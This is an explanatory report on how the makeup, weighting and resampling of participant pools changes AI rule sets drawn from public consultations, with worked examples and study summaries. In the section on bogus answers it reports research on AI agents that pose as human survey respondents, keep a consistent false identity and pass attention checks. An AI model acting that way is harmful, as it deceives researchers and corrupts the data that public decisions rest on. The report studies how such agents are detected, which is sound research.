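When Mercer and colleagues added the political characteristics to the weighting, estimates of opinions changed as well as estimates of facts. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law, fell from 51% to 46%. A shift of that size in a consultation could move many statements across a fixed cut-off.

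### Bogus and AI-generated answers

Meng's equation assumes genuine answers. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. They classified 4% to 7% of the interviews from opt-in sources as bogus, compared with 1% in two panels recruited through random samples of home addresses. The opt-in figure is lower than the 18% in Mercer's later survey, but the two studies used different definitions.

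Giving more weight to an underrepresented group also gives more influence to impostors who claim to belong to it. Suppose 20 of the 100 participants who say they are over 60 are impostors who agree with everything. Measured support in the group then rises from 40% to 52%, which adds 1.2 points to overall support without weights and 3.6 points with them. If 31 were impostors, the weighted result would pass the cut-off.

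Kennedy and colleagues, and later Mercer, found that bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to be Hispanic. Such false claims can badly distort polls of small groups. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to believe that the Holocaust was a myth, a result that was almost certainly wrong.

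Some checks for bogus respondents work less well than Mercer's trap questions. Kennedy and colleagues told respondents to choose "Silver" from a list if they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus ones passed.

AI systems can also pose as participants. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed nearly all standard attention checks while keeping a consistent demographic identity.

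It is less clear how common such agents are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, collected answers from seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% also failed at least one, and the difference from Prolific was not statistically significant. Some failures may also come from people who pasted in text. The tests never caught one agent whose designer knew them, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1.

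Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that monitors its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a Prolific-funded study found probable AI text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders cannot verify this because Prolific has not released its detection tool. Both the Prolific-funded study and Zhang and colleagues' study point to Mechanical Turk as by far the worst source.

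AI-generated answers could be a particular problem for consultations about AI. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents who failed the tests gave using AI to complete surveys an average ethical rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Removing those who failed lowered the average among Mechanical Turk respondents from 2.33 to 1.22.

Chatbots may also influence which statements participants propose. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. If many participants asked a chatbot to write their statements, the list could lack ideas they would otherwise have proposed, and weighting the votes would not restore them.

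### Missing votes and opinion groups

Weighting by age assumes that people who don't vote on a statement would answer like people of the same age who do. This assumption fails if people's opinions affect whether they vote. Suppose supporters over 60 are twice as likely to vote on the statement as opponents over 60, perhaps because opponents find the topic unpleasant and leave. Measured support in their age group is then 57% instead of 40%. With weights recalculated for this statement, the weighted total is 69.6%, about 5 points too high. The same missing votes would raise the unweighted total by only about 2 points.

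Other votes are missing because the platform never showed the statement to the participant. If the software records each statement's chance of being shown, organisers can correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of that chance, so a vote that had a one-in-ten chance of being collected counts ten times. Meng notes that such weights remove bias when the probabilities are known, but that small errors in low probabilities can greatly distort the results. The software can't record the chance that a bored or offended participant will continue.

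Organisers who use Polis must also choose whether weights affect only the count of agreements or the opinion groups too. The procedure Polis's developers describe has no step for demographic weighting. If weights affect only the count, overrepresented people still have the most influence on how the software divides participants into groups.

If the grouping also uses the weights, people over 60 are more likely to get a group of their own. Raising their share from 10% to 30% more than doubles the variation in votes produced by a given gap between them and everyone else. A group of their own would give them close to a veto under group-aware consensus, which could matter more than the 7-point change in overall support. However, chance patterns in the votes of 100 people would also affect the map more.

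Kroner Dale and colleagues had less need for weights, because they used quotas to recruit a pool that matched US adults on gender, ethnicity, region and income. It still had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24. Polis divided participants into groups of 773 and 273, with more Republicans in the smaller one. Weighting by party would probably give the smaller group only a little more influence on the map, since the imbalance was slight. Organisers could calculate the groups with and without weights and check which statements move from one group to the other.

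### Adults, users or the world

Weighting requires a target population, and different targets can produce different rules from the same votes. Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of a country's adults, 20% of the world's adults and 12% of a product's users. If each age group in these populations would vote as it did in the pool, support is 64.5% among the country's adults, 68% among the world's adults and 70.8% among users, and only the support among users is high enough to adopt the rule.

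Users have a good claim to decide because they live with the system's behaviour. But a rule set weighted to current users would tend to confirm what the company already does, since people who dislike how a product behaves may have stopped using it. Non-users are also affected, for example when other people use a chatbot to write political messages. A company that weights by users also has to decide whether someone who uses its product all day should count for more than someone who uses it once a month. Outsiders would find it hard to check the result because only the company has the usage figures.

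OpenAI says it wants its systems to reflect the values of everyone it serves, but its account of the consultation does not mention weighting. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. To match that share, each US participant would need a weight of about 0.13. People in countries without participants would still have no weight, nor would people who cannot read English. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several default settings for different perspectives, which would make the choice of a single target less important.

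### One person, one vote

In the example, a vote from a participant over 60 counts almost four times as much as one from a younger participant. This seems to violate "one person, one vote", and younger participants who spent just as long on the task might reasonably feel cheated.

A consultation uses 1,000 people to estimate the views of millions who had no chance to vote, so the objection is weaker than it would be if the participants were making rules only for themselves. If participants' votes count equally, people over 60 have a third of the influence that their share of the population would justify, while younger people have 1.3 times theirs. Organisers therefore have to choose between equality among participants and equality in the target population. If they claim that a rule set reflects the population, equality in the population seems more important.

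More seriously, organisers decide which inequalities to correct. Weighting by age but not by income or religion is a political choice, and someone who has already seen the votes could pick weights that produce the rule they prefer. Organisers can limit this risk by publishing the target population, the characteristics used for weighting and any cap on the weights before voting begins, and by reporting both weighted and unweighted results afterwards. Weighting also makes the 100 older participants stand in for millions of people who did not choose them and may not share their views.

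Organizers can avoid much of the conflict between equal votes and a representative pool through recruitment. If 300 of the 1,000 participants are over 60, the pool matches the population on age, so each person can have an equal vote and the effective sample size is 1,000 instead of 692 with weighting.

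## What happens when the participant pool changes

Organizers who want a balanced pool have to decide which traits to balance, and that depends on which differences between people change the result. Few studies directly compare AI rule sets written by different pools, so most of the evidence comes from studies where different people answered the same question about something else, such as which chatbot they preferred or how a city should spend its money.

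### Choosing a chatbot for other people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. Most of them chatted with some of 21 language models. They each wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The models are long out of date, but the ratings can still show how much a collective choice depends on who makes it.

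Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group picking one chatbot for everyone. They drew 100 people at random from a US sample roughly matched to the census, found the model those people had rated highest on average, and checked how the whole US sample had rated it. They repeated this many times, then did the same with groups of 10, 20 and 50 people, and with groups of 100 who were all men, all white, or all 45 or older.

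Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. One reason is that nobody rated every model. In similar draws from the whole dataset, each model had about 63 raters on average in a sample of 100 participants, and about six in a sample of 10.

Samples drawn from a single group tended to pick worse models for people outside it. For the US population as a whole, a sample of 100 men chose worse models than a representative sample of 100 people. A sample of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better models than the representative sample, but those models were worse for non-white participants. The slight advantage may be noise, or a white-only sample may identify the majority's favourite more reliably because all its ratings come from the majority. Either way, organisers who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the white-only sample, even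 though it served non-white participants worse.

Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside other models. With four answers on the screen, a model picked at random would be first 25% of the time. Researchers can therefore use a better sample to find the model that disappoints the fewest people, but most people will still prefer a different one.

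The simulation has several weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues did not train any models on the different groups' ratings. The subgroups were small, and the people who chose the model came from the same sample as the people who judged the choice. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so men and women may have favoured different models because they talked about different things. The topic clearly affected the rankings. One model ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects and low when participants could ask about anything, and another did the reverse. But the results were similar for the UK sample and when the researchers filled in the missing ratings with predictions.

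Before the conversations, participants also rated how important various model behaviours were. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. If those ratings follow a bell curve, about 56% of participants rated this behaviour above the midpoint. A moderately different pool could reverse that majority, but hardly any pool would reject a rule requiring accuracy.

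### Simulated juries and voting rules

The effect of a different pool also depends on how organisers combine its votes. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) varied both the pool and the method of combining votes, using simulated jurors instead of people. Each juror was a list of six numbers representing how much it valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical values by hand for three centuries. For example, three quarters of the 16th-century jurors were "traditionalists" who valued authority and purity highly and gave equality a negative weight, while 70% of the 21st-century jurors were "progressives" with roughly the opposite priorities.

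Juries of 30 then ranked candidate answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Each century had its own juries, and mixed juries had ten jurors from each century. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and applied four voting rules. Plurality counts first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Borda gives each answer points based on its place in each ranking, and Copeland picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

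The table gives the number of the answer that won most often. Two numbers mean that the voting rules disagreed.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 |

On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury's winning answer was the 16th century's under plurality and instant runoff, but the 20th century's under Borda and Copeland. The 16th-century jurors had very similar rankings, so they probably concentrated their first choices on one answer while the other 20 jurors split theirs. A third of a jury that agrees can win when the rule depends mainly on first choices, even if it would lose under a rule that uses whole rankings.

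Chance also affected the outcome. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of mixed-jury draws. Two mixed juries drawn independently would therefore pick the same winner at most 37% of the time, even though they had the same number of jurors from each century.

Freedman's experiment is useful mainly as evidence that changing who takes part can matter under one voting rule and not under another. The same applies to a consultation choosing between a simple 70% cut-off and group-aware consensus. The experiment is not evidence of how much real groups disagree, since the centuries disagreed because Freedman gave them different values.

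### Changed opinions and changed turnout in Austin

In May and June 2020, the city of Austin, Texas, asked residents online how they would redistribute its budget among 11 services. They could cut any service by up to 5%, but had to spend the savings on other services. On 25 May, while the consultation was open, police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. Daily responses soon rose from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000, and support for cutting the police budget rose from 43% to 93%. The combined budget from the early responses was identical to the city's own proposal, while the combined budget from the later responses cut police funding by 3%, or $13 million.

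In *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) examined whether opinions had shifted because people changed their minds or because different people responded. Between the earlier and later responses, the share of respondents under 35 rose from 31% to 76%, and the share who rented rose from 36% to 66%. But when they reweighted the responses to match the city by age, home ownership or race, similar shifts in opinion remained.

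A calculation also suggests that age was not the whole explanation. If support for cuts had stayed the same among people under 35 and over 35, the change in ages would have raised overall support only to about 80%, even if everyone under 35 had supported cuts from the start.

However, weighting by age cannot show whether the 25-year-olds who responded in June held the same views in May. Gelauff and Goel say that daily responses rose about a hundredfold. If nobody had changed their mind, responses from supporters of cuts would have had to rise about 216-fold and those from everyone else about 12-fold. Such a huge difference is possible when people are sharing a consultation on social media because of its question about police funding.

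The city's second consultation, in 2021, received 1,525 valid responses from people who resembled the early respondents of 2020. This time, 33% wanted to cut police funding significantly and 28% wanted to increase it significantly. These figures are hard to compare with those from 2020 because the city had already moved some of the police budget elsewhere and respondents no longer had to balance their cuts and increases.

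In a follow-up survey, 40% of respondents said that their ideal police force had become smaller over the past one or two years, while 25% said it had become larger. Gelauff and Goel conclude that opinions did change. This seems right, but only 204 people answered the survey, all volunteers, and they had to recall their earlier views. Their views also shifted in both directions, so changed minds are unlikely to explain most of the jump from 43% to 93%. Gelauff and Goel say that people who wanted substantial police cuts seem to have turned out in much greater numbers in 2020 than in 2021.

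The Austin results also show how a fixed cut-off differs in practice from a fixed-length list. Support for higher fees fell in general, and support for raising the fees for renting city facilities fell from 67% to 40%. But golf fees and fire permits remained the most popular fees to raise, and ambulance fees the least popular. A 50% cut-off would therefore have dropped the rental fee increase, while a list of the two most popular increases would have stayed the same.

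If a serious AI accident makes the news while a consultation on AI rules is open, the organisers could face the same problem. Comparing votes by date would reveal a sudden shift, but they would need to ask some of the early participants again to tell whether people had changed their minds or different people were taking part.

### Balancing demographics and balancing values

People can also differ in their priorities for AI without differing much in age, gender or politics. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* measured this among US adults with ten scenarios, one for each pair of values from safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The AI can either write it, which respects the user's autonomy, or first talk through the user's finances, which the survey counts as helpfulness.

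After exclusions, 1,649 participants remained. Safety was the top priority for 32.6% of them, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. The equity-first group was the smallest but had the strongest preference, with an average gap of 0.20 between the weights its members gave to their first and second values, compared with 0.08 for people who put safety first.

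Demographics predicted these priorities poorly. People who rated themselves as better with technology gave autonomy less weight (a correlation of −0.11). Older people gave autonomy slightly more weight (0.09) and equity slightly less (−0.08). Conservatives gave equity less weight than progressives (−0.11). A correlation of 0.1 means one variable explains about 1% of the variation in the other.

A correlation can be turned into a gap in support between two groups:

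gap = r × √(p(1 − p)) / √(w(1 − w))

Here r is the correlation between belonging to a group and agreeing with a statement, p is overall support and w is the group's share of the population. Suppose again that people over 60 make up 30% of the population but 10% of participants, and that overall support is 70%. If r is 0.1, the gap is 10 percentage points, and correcting the group's share moves measured support by 0.20 × 10, or 2 points. In the earlier example, the gap was 35 points and the correction moved measured support by 7 points.

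If five statements lie at each percentage point around the cut-off, and correcting for age moves each of them up or down by 2 points, about ten will cross it. With 140 votes per statement, about 22 cross between two runs by chance alone. If the correlation between age and opinion (r) is 0.03, the correction moves only about three across the cut-off. Demographic weighting is therefore fairly unimportant, though not completely, because demographics are only weakly linked to opinions.

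A pool skewed by values could misrepresent the population much more. Suppose that people who put equity first are three times as likely to take part as everyone else, perhaps because they care strongly or because the organisers recruited through campaign groups. They make up 7.6% of the population but about 20% of the pool. If 97% of them and 67% of everyone else support a statement, support is 69.3% in the population but 72.9% in the pool, so the statement wrongly passes a 70% cut-off.

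Demographic checks would hardly detect this change. If 60% of equity-first people and 50% of everyone else are women, the pool contains 52.0% women instead of 50.8%. Weighting by gender would reduce the 3.7-point error by only about 0.02 points. The organisers could therefore publish a table showing an almost perfectly balanced pool and still have the wrong rule.

A shift of this size could matter for some of the survey's own scenarios. The majorities ranged from 52% to 74% of participants who gave consistent answers, and three of the ten were below 55%.

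These calculations assume that the survey's correlations apply to statements in a consultation, which may not be true. Each value appeared in only four of the ten pairs, so the survey measured individual priorities only roughly, which weakens correlations. Many participants also did not have a clear ranking of the five values. Of the 504 who answered all ten pairs consistently, only 22.6% made choices that fit a single ranking, about twice the share expected from random choices. Some people may therefore have been classed as putting equity first partly by chance.

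Demographics can also matter more for specific topics than for broad values, as with the Black raters in Rastogi and colleagues' study of harmful images. In Kirk and colleagues' data, one model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another seven places lower among those from Asia. Demographic balance is probably more important in a consultation about political content or insults than in one about how detailed answers should be.

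Organisers could balance the participant pool by both demographics and people's attitudes to and use of AI. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a consultation with a representative sample of the US public about chatbots and mental health. The researchers broke down support by age, gender, religion, party, ethnicity, education and income, and by how optimistic people were about AI and how often they used it. A breakdown like this can show whether a popular rule depends on the votes of AI enthusiasts.

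To correct for a skew in values, as with interest in AI, organisers need a good population survey with the same questions. They would also have to choose the questions, and a pool balanced on five values may still be skewed on a sixth.

### Participants in bad faith

Some people may take part to sabotage the rules. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for a process in which citizens propose rules and a committee decides which to adopt. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. Half the seats went to developers, whom the researchers assumed to be honest, and the rest to randomly chosen citizens.

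In the most damaging attack, bad actors proposed harmful rules 90% of the time, while honest citizens did so by mistake 5% of the time. Honest committee members correctly judged whether a proposal was harmful 85% of the time. Bad actors on the committee voted for harmful proposals and against harmless ones 95% of the time. A run counted as a success if at most 10% of the adopted rules were harmful.

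The process succeeded in at least 95% of runs as long as no more than 55% of citizens were bad actors. In another attack, bad actors mostly proposed harmless rules but flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. The process tolerated up to 80% bad actors in that case, although the committee fell far behind and many good proposals never reached a vote. Even without any bad actors, about a quarter of good proposals never became rules, mainly because the committee could handle only 20 items per round.

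The first of these thresholds depends heavily on how many bad actors happen to be drawn for the committee. If 60% of citizens are bad actors, an average committee has 15 of them. A harmful proposal then gets about 20 of the 25 votes it needs and almost always fails. If 18 bad actors are drawn, it gets about 22, and voting errors let a noticeable number of harmful proposals through. This probably explains why only 2% of rules were harmful in the typical run at 60%, yet 27% of runs failed.

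The threshold depends even more on how many seats honest developers hold. Under the simulation's assumptions, a committee of only citizens would adopt the average harmful proposal once about 44% of them were bad actors. Beltoft and colleagues also varied the number of developer seats. When at least 75% of citizens acted in bad faith and used a mixture of the two attacks, the median share of adopted rules that were harmless was zero with developers in a quarter of the seats, 58% with half and 100% with three quarters. But giving developers three quarters of the seats leaves the public little power, and the developers might have interests of their own.

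A simulation like this can show where a process is likely to break, given certain assumptions. This one suggests that organisers should worry about the committee's workload and draw its members more than once. It can't show how many bad actors a real consultation would attract. It assumes that committee members make mistakes independently, but if a cleverly worded proposal fooled most of them at once, a large honest majority would offer much less protection. It also treats each rule as either harmful or not, whereas people in real consultations often disagree about which rules are harmful.

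Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording such disagreements instead of always choosing a winner. Their rule set would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious objections left after deliberation. A contested provision includes the main wording and at least one minority wording, along with who proposed each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the decision for later, for example when countries have conflicting laws.

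A contested label could make a rule set less sensitive to who takes part. If one pool supports a rule by 52% to 48% and another rejects it by the same margin, an ordinary 50% cut-off includes the rule for the first pool and excludes it for the second. With the label, both versions of the rule could appear for either pool, and only their order would change. The developer would still have to decide what the AI system does, which the proposal leaves to training and deployment.

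The "contested" label might not help everyone, though. A disagreement qualifies only if it is about values rather than facts, persists after informed discussion, and belongs to a constituency, which the proposal links to people's social position. If people who put equity first are spread almost evenly across ages, genders and parties, they may have trouble showing that they are a constituency.

### Proportional and deliberately unrepresentative samples

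Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, deliberately recruited an unrepresentative pool, which most of the studies so far treat as a mistake. They wanted chatbot rules from people whom existing technology often harms and developers tend to treat as "edge cases". They held eight online focus groups in the United States with 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each community met separately.

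The researchers first asked experts for examples of hateful or harmful speech aimed at each community. They had one language model provoke another into producing conversations on these themes, then chose ambiguous ones, because obviously harmless or offensive answers would have left participants little to discuss. Participants rated how appropriate the answers were and explained their ratings, then discussed the answers for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers turned the discussions into rules, asked experts on the communities to review them, and compared them with three sets of rules from AI developers.

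Bergman and colleagues conclude that such discussions are valuable for bringing out views that would otherwise stay hidden. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who took part, because the focus groups discussed harmful speech about their own communities, while developers write rules for many other purposes and with other methods. A cleaner test would hold the same discussions, with the same moderator, among 44 people recruited at random.

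Unrepresentative samples are easiest to justify when organisers are looking for problems they don't know about. Suppose a community makes up 3% of the population and 20% of its members would notice a certain problem. A random sample of 44 people has a 23% chance of including at least one community member who would notice it. If the organisers recruit 12 people from that community instead, the chance is 93%. The participants may also speak more openly among people with similar experiences, and they can explain what is wrong with an answer, which they couldn't do by voting.

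A second argument is that a proportional sample can be unfair, because it gives equal weight to people who would suffer from a bad rule and people who would never notice it. If a rule mainly protects one group from insults, giving that group 3% of the votes seems hard to justify.

But 12 people are too few to show how common a view is within their community, let alone outside it. As with oversampling, organisers have to choose the groups. Bergman and colleagues chose groups partly because they had a history of marginalisation and partly because they were feasible to recruit, and all participants had to speak fluent English. Recruiting religious conservatives or people with disabilities instead might have led to different rules, and no sampling theory determines which choice is correct.

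Proportional samples avoid most of these choices. Organisers can defend them to people who dislike the result, since everyone in the target population has roughly the same chance of being included. In Kirk and colleagues' simulations, large representative samples mostly did better than small or restricted ones, including for people the restricted samples left out. A proportional sample is therefore the natural choice for estimating how much support a rule has.

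A consultation can also combine the two kinds of sample. Small groups of people with relevant experience could write statements, and a representative sample could then vote on them. This would reduce the risk that nobody proposes an important rule, without letting 44 people decide for everyone. The majority could still reject the rule, unless organisers decided in advance that it needs the support of the people it is meant to protect.

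## Resampling and repeating a consultation to test its stability

The most direct way to test how much a rule set depends on its participants is to repeat the whole consultation with new people. Few organisers can afford this, so the usual substitute is a bootstrap, which treats the existing participants as a stand-in for the population and repeatedly draws new pools from them. The formula for a statement's chance of selection covers only one statement and a simple cut-off, but a bootstrap reruns whatever calculation the organisers used, so it can also account for opinion groups, weights and fixed-length lists.

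### The procedure

For a consultation like Anthropic's, with 1,002 participants, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,002 participants at random from the pool, with replacement, and keep all of each person's votes.
2. Recalculate the opinion groups from these votes.
3. Recalculate the score of every statement.
4. Apply the original selection rule, for example by taking statements from the top until the list has 95 ideas.
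5. Merge statements that express the same idea.
6. Save the resulting list, then repeat the first five steps about 1,000 times.

Each draw leaves out about 37% of the participants and includes some of the others more than once. A principle's inclusion frequency is the share of the 1,000 lists that contain it.

Suppose the cut-off is 70% and each statement has 140 votes. A statement with 71% observed support passes in about 60% of the draws, and one with 69% passes in about 40%. The original list includes the first and leaves out the second, but the votes give little reason to treat them differently. With 1,000 draws, an inclusion frequency has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 draws.

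An inclusion frequency can differ widely from the chance that a new consultation would select the statement. If true support is exactly 70%, that chance is 50%. But the bootstrap starts from observed support, which may be several points too high or too low, so the inclusion frequency is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one consultation out of ten, it will exceed 90%.

Organisers can also report how much the lists overlap by dividing the number of principles that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two lists of 95 principles share 84, the overlap is 84/106, or 0.79. Two lists of 95 drawn at random from 275 statements would share about 33, for an overlap of 0.21.

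The resampled lists should be compared with each other, because comparing them with the original list makes the result look too stable. In the earlier example with five statements per percentage point of support, two independent consultations differ on about 22 statements, as do two resampled lists, but a resampled list differs from the original on only about 15. Comparing with the original leaves out that list's own sampling error, because every resample shares it.

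A bootstrap has to calculate the opinion groups from the final votes, and Gelauff found that this often gives a different number of groups from the one Polis reported. Organisers should therefore first recalculate the groups for the original participants and use that result as the baseline. Otherwise they may blame a change of participants for a difference that came from the software.

They should also record how many groups each draw produces. A statement with 88% agreement in every group passes Anthropic's cut-off with two groups but not with three. If 70% of draws produce two groups and the rest produce three, the statement will pass in about 70% of them, even if its support is known perfectly.

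### Why whole participants must be redrawn

Redrawing the 38,252 votes individually, instead of redrawing participants with all their votes, makes little difference to the support for a single statement, because each vote on it comes from a different person. It does matter for results that combine several statements, because one person's votes are related. For example, a pool with many permissive participants pushes dozens of statements over a fixed cut-off together. Redrawing single votes mixes permissive and strict participants in nearly the same proportions every time, so this kind of variation disappears.

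Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out the size of the error for tables such as film ratings, where each person rates many films and each film has many raters. If N is the number of ratings, the variance of the overall average is

(ν_A × σ_A² + ν_B × σ_B² + σ_E²) / N

Here σ_A² is the variation between people, σ_B² the variation between films, and σ_E² the remaining variation. ν_A is the number of films each person rates if everyone rates the same number, and otherwise it is larger than the average number rated per person. ν_B is the corresponding figure for raters per film. A bootstrap that redraws single ratings gives approximately the same formula, but with ν_A and ν_B both replaced by 1. In data from the film service Netflix, ν_A was about 646 and ν_B about 56,200, so replacing them with 1 caused a very large error.

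For Anthropic's consultation, ν_A is at least 38. If the list of statements is fixed and 10% of the variation in votes comes from some people being more inclined to agree than others, then at ν_A = 38 the variance of average agreement is 38 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 4.7 times what it would be if all votes were independent. The standard error is 2.2 times as large, so the 38,252 votes estimate average agreement only about as precisely as 8,100 independent votes would.

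Redrawing single votes would also distort the opinion groups. Each draw would usually keep everyone but leave out about 37% of each person's answers. The draws would show what might have happened if the same people had answered fewer statements, but the organisers want to know what other people would have done.

Owen's solution is to resample people and films separately, then use the ratings that the selected people gave the selected films. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the example of a draw that includes a participant twice and an item three times, so that participant's answer to that item counts six times. No bootstrap can estimate the variance exactly when both people and items vary, but Owen shows that this one usually overestimates it only slightly.

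For a rule set, redrawing the statements as well is useful for overall figures, such as the share of statements that pass. It makes less sense for inclusion frequencies, because a statement missing from a draw can't be selected however popular it is, and copies of the same statement would take up several places on a fixed-length list.

A similar problem arises if a statement drops out whenever a draw omits its author. Its inclusion frequency then can't exceed 63%, even if everyone supports it. That limit is too low, since new participants might have proposed the same idea. Organisers can instead count an idea as proposed if the draw includes at least one person who submitted it. An idea with two authors then remains available in 86% of draws, and one with three authors in 95%. To do this, organisers would have to identify which original submissions proposed the same idea, including the duplicates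 that moderators removed.

### Matching principles across runs

When only the voters change, each statement keeps its number, so a computer can count how often it passes. Merging statements is harder to repeat. Three people merged Anthropic's by hand, and doing that 1,000 times would be impractical. Organisers can instead decide once, before resampling, which statements express which ideas, and count an idea as included whenever at least one of its statements passes.

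An idea tends to be more stable than any single statement that expresses it. Huang and colleagues merged a statement about thoughtful and truthful answers with another about giving information honestly. If two such statements each pass in half of the draws, at least one of them will probably pass in 50% to 75% of draws, depending on how often they pass together. Reporting only how often each statement passes would make the shared idea look less stable than it is.

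When a consultation is actually repeated, participants write new statements, so someone has to match principles that are worded differently. *Beyond Preferences* automates a similar task. Its software turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and groups principles whose embeddings are close enough. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.42 because it worked well in their experiments, and a stricter one of 0.3 for the final merging. A different threshold would change the groups. A rule and its opposite can also have similar embeddings because they share most of their words, so people still need to check the matches.

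People also find some principles hard to match. When Huang and colleagues compared the public's principles with Anthropic's, they had to decide whether a rule against sexual harassment matched a broader one against insulting, harassing or hateful answers. They counted it as a borderline match.

Decisions about which principles match can matter more than sampling error. Suppose two consultations each produce 75 principles, and overlap is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct principles across both lists. A strict reader who finds 40 matches would calculate an overlap of 40/110, or 0.36, while a lenient reader who finds 55 would calculate 55/95, or 0.58. Organisers could have two people match the lists without knowing which consultation each principle came from, and report both a strict and a lenient figure. The same people could also match two lists that another team had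 drafted from the same votes, to show how much of the difference comes from editing.

### Stability selection

Statisticians have a similar problem when they search thousands of genes for the few that affect a trait, since a slightly different sample often gives a different list. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposes running the search on many random halves of the data and keeping the genes selected in a large share of them. It recommends setting the minimum share between 60% and 90% and finds 100 random halves sufficient.

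Researchers tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with measurements for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the data for all but six genes, so that any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production could only be due to chance. A standard method chose a model that included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. When the researchers added some randomness to the search itself, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

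Results from a random half of the participants vary around the full result about as much as results from a bootstrap draw do, and the half contains no duplicates, which clustering software might treat as tight groups. But halving the pool also halves the number of votes, so the votes that Polis adds to each group count for more. If 90% of the voters in each of two groups agree with a statement, its group-aware consensus is 0.79 with 70 voters per group and 0.77 with 35. A bootstrap avoids this because each draw has as many participants as the original pool.

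Organisers could use stability selection and adopt only the statements that pass in, say, 80% of draws. With a simple cut-off of 70% and 140 votes per statement, this amounts to raising the cut-off to about 73%. The rule set would be shorter and better supported, but the statements near 73% would now be uncertain. If statements are as common near 73% as near 70%, about as many would change between consultations as before.

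Resampling is more useful when statements have different numbers of votes or when the opinion groups are unstable. To pass in 80% of draws, a statement with 35 votes needs about 76% observed support, while one with 560 votes needs less than 72%. This protects the list against chance results, but makes it harder for statements submitted late, which have had less time to collect votes, to get in. A statement that passes only under one particular grouping of participants would also tend to drop out.

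Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that results changed little when items had to be selected in at least 60% of resamples or in as many as 90%. This may not hold for a consultation, where many statements have nearly the same support. With five statements per percentage point of support, raising the threshold from 60% to 90% of resamples would remove about 19 principles.

They also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections:

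expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × s)

Here q is the average number of items selected in each run, s is the number of candidates and π is the threshold. If each run selects 95 of 275 statements and the threshold is 90%, the limit is 95² / (0.8 × 275), or 41, which is too high to be very useful. Keeping the limit to one would mean selecting at most 14 statements in each run.

The proof also assumes that all false candidates have the same chance of selection. Shuffled genes may nearly meet this assumption, but unpopular statements don't, because one with 69% support is far more likely to pass a 70% cut-off than one with 20%. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) describes later bounds that don't need the assumption. In a consultation, someone would still have to define a false selection, for example as a principle whose true support is below the cut-off.

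### Split halves, omitted groups and different weights

Organisers can also divide the participants at random into two halves and produce a rule set from each. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses such pairs in its version of stability selection, and its error bound holds even for a single pair. The main advantage for a consultation is that separate teams can merge and edit the rules in each list by hand. The comparison then includes differences in human judgement, which would be impractical to test with 1,000 draws.

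Each half of a split consultation has only half the votes, so the lists from the two halves differ more than lists from two full consultations would. In the example with 22 differences between full consultations, two halves would differ on about 31. Dividing the number of differences between halves by √2 gives a rough estimate for full consultations.

But if everyone took part in the same Polis conversation, both halves voted on one shared list of statements. To test whether different people would have written different statements, organisers need to separate the halves before anyone writes. They could run two conversations of 500 people each, with different moderators and editors, and compare the results. Both conversations could still contribute to the final rules, so the money for the test would not be wasted.

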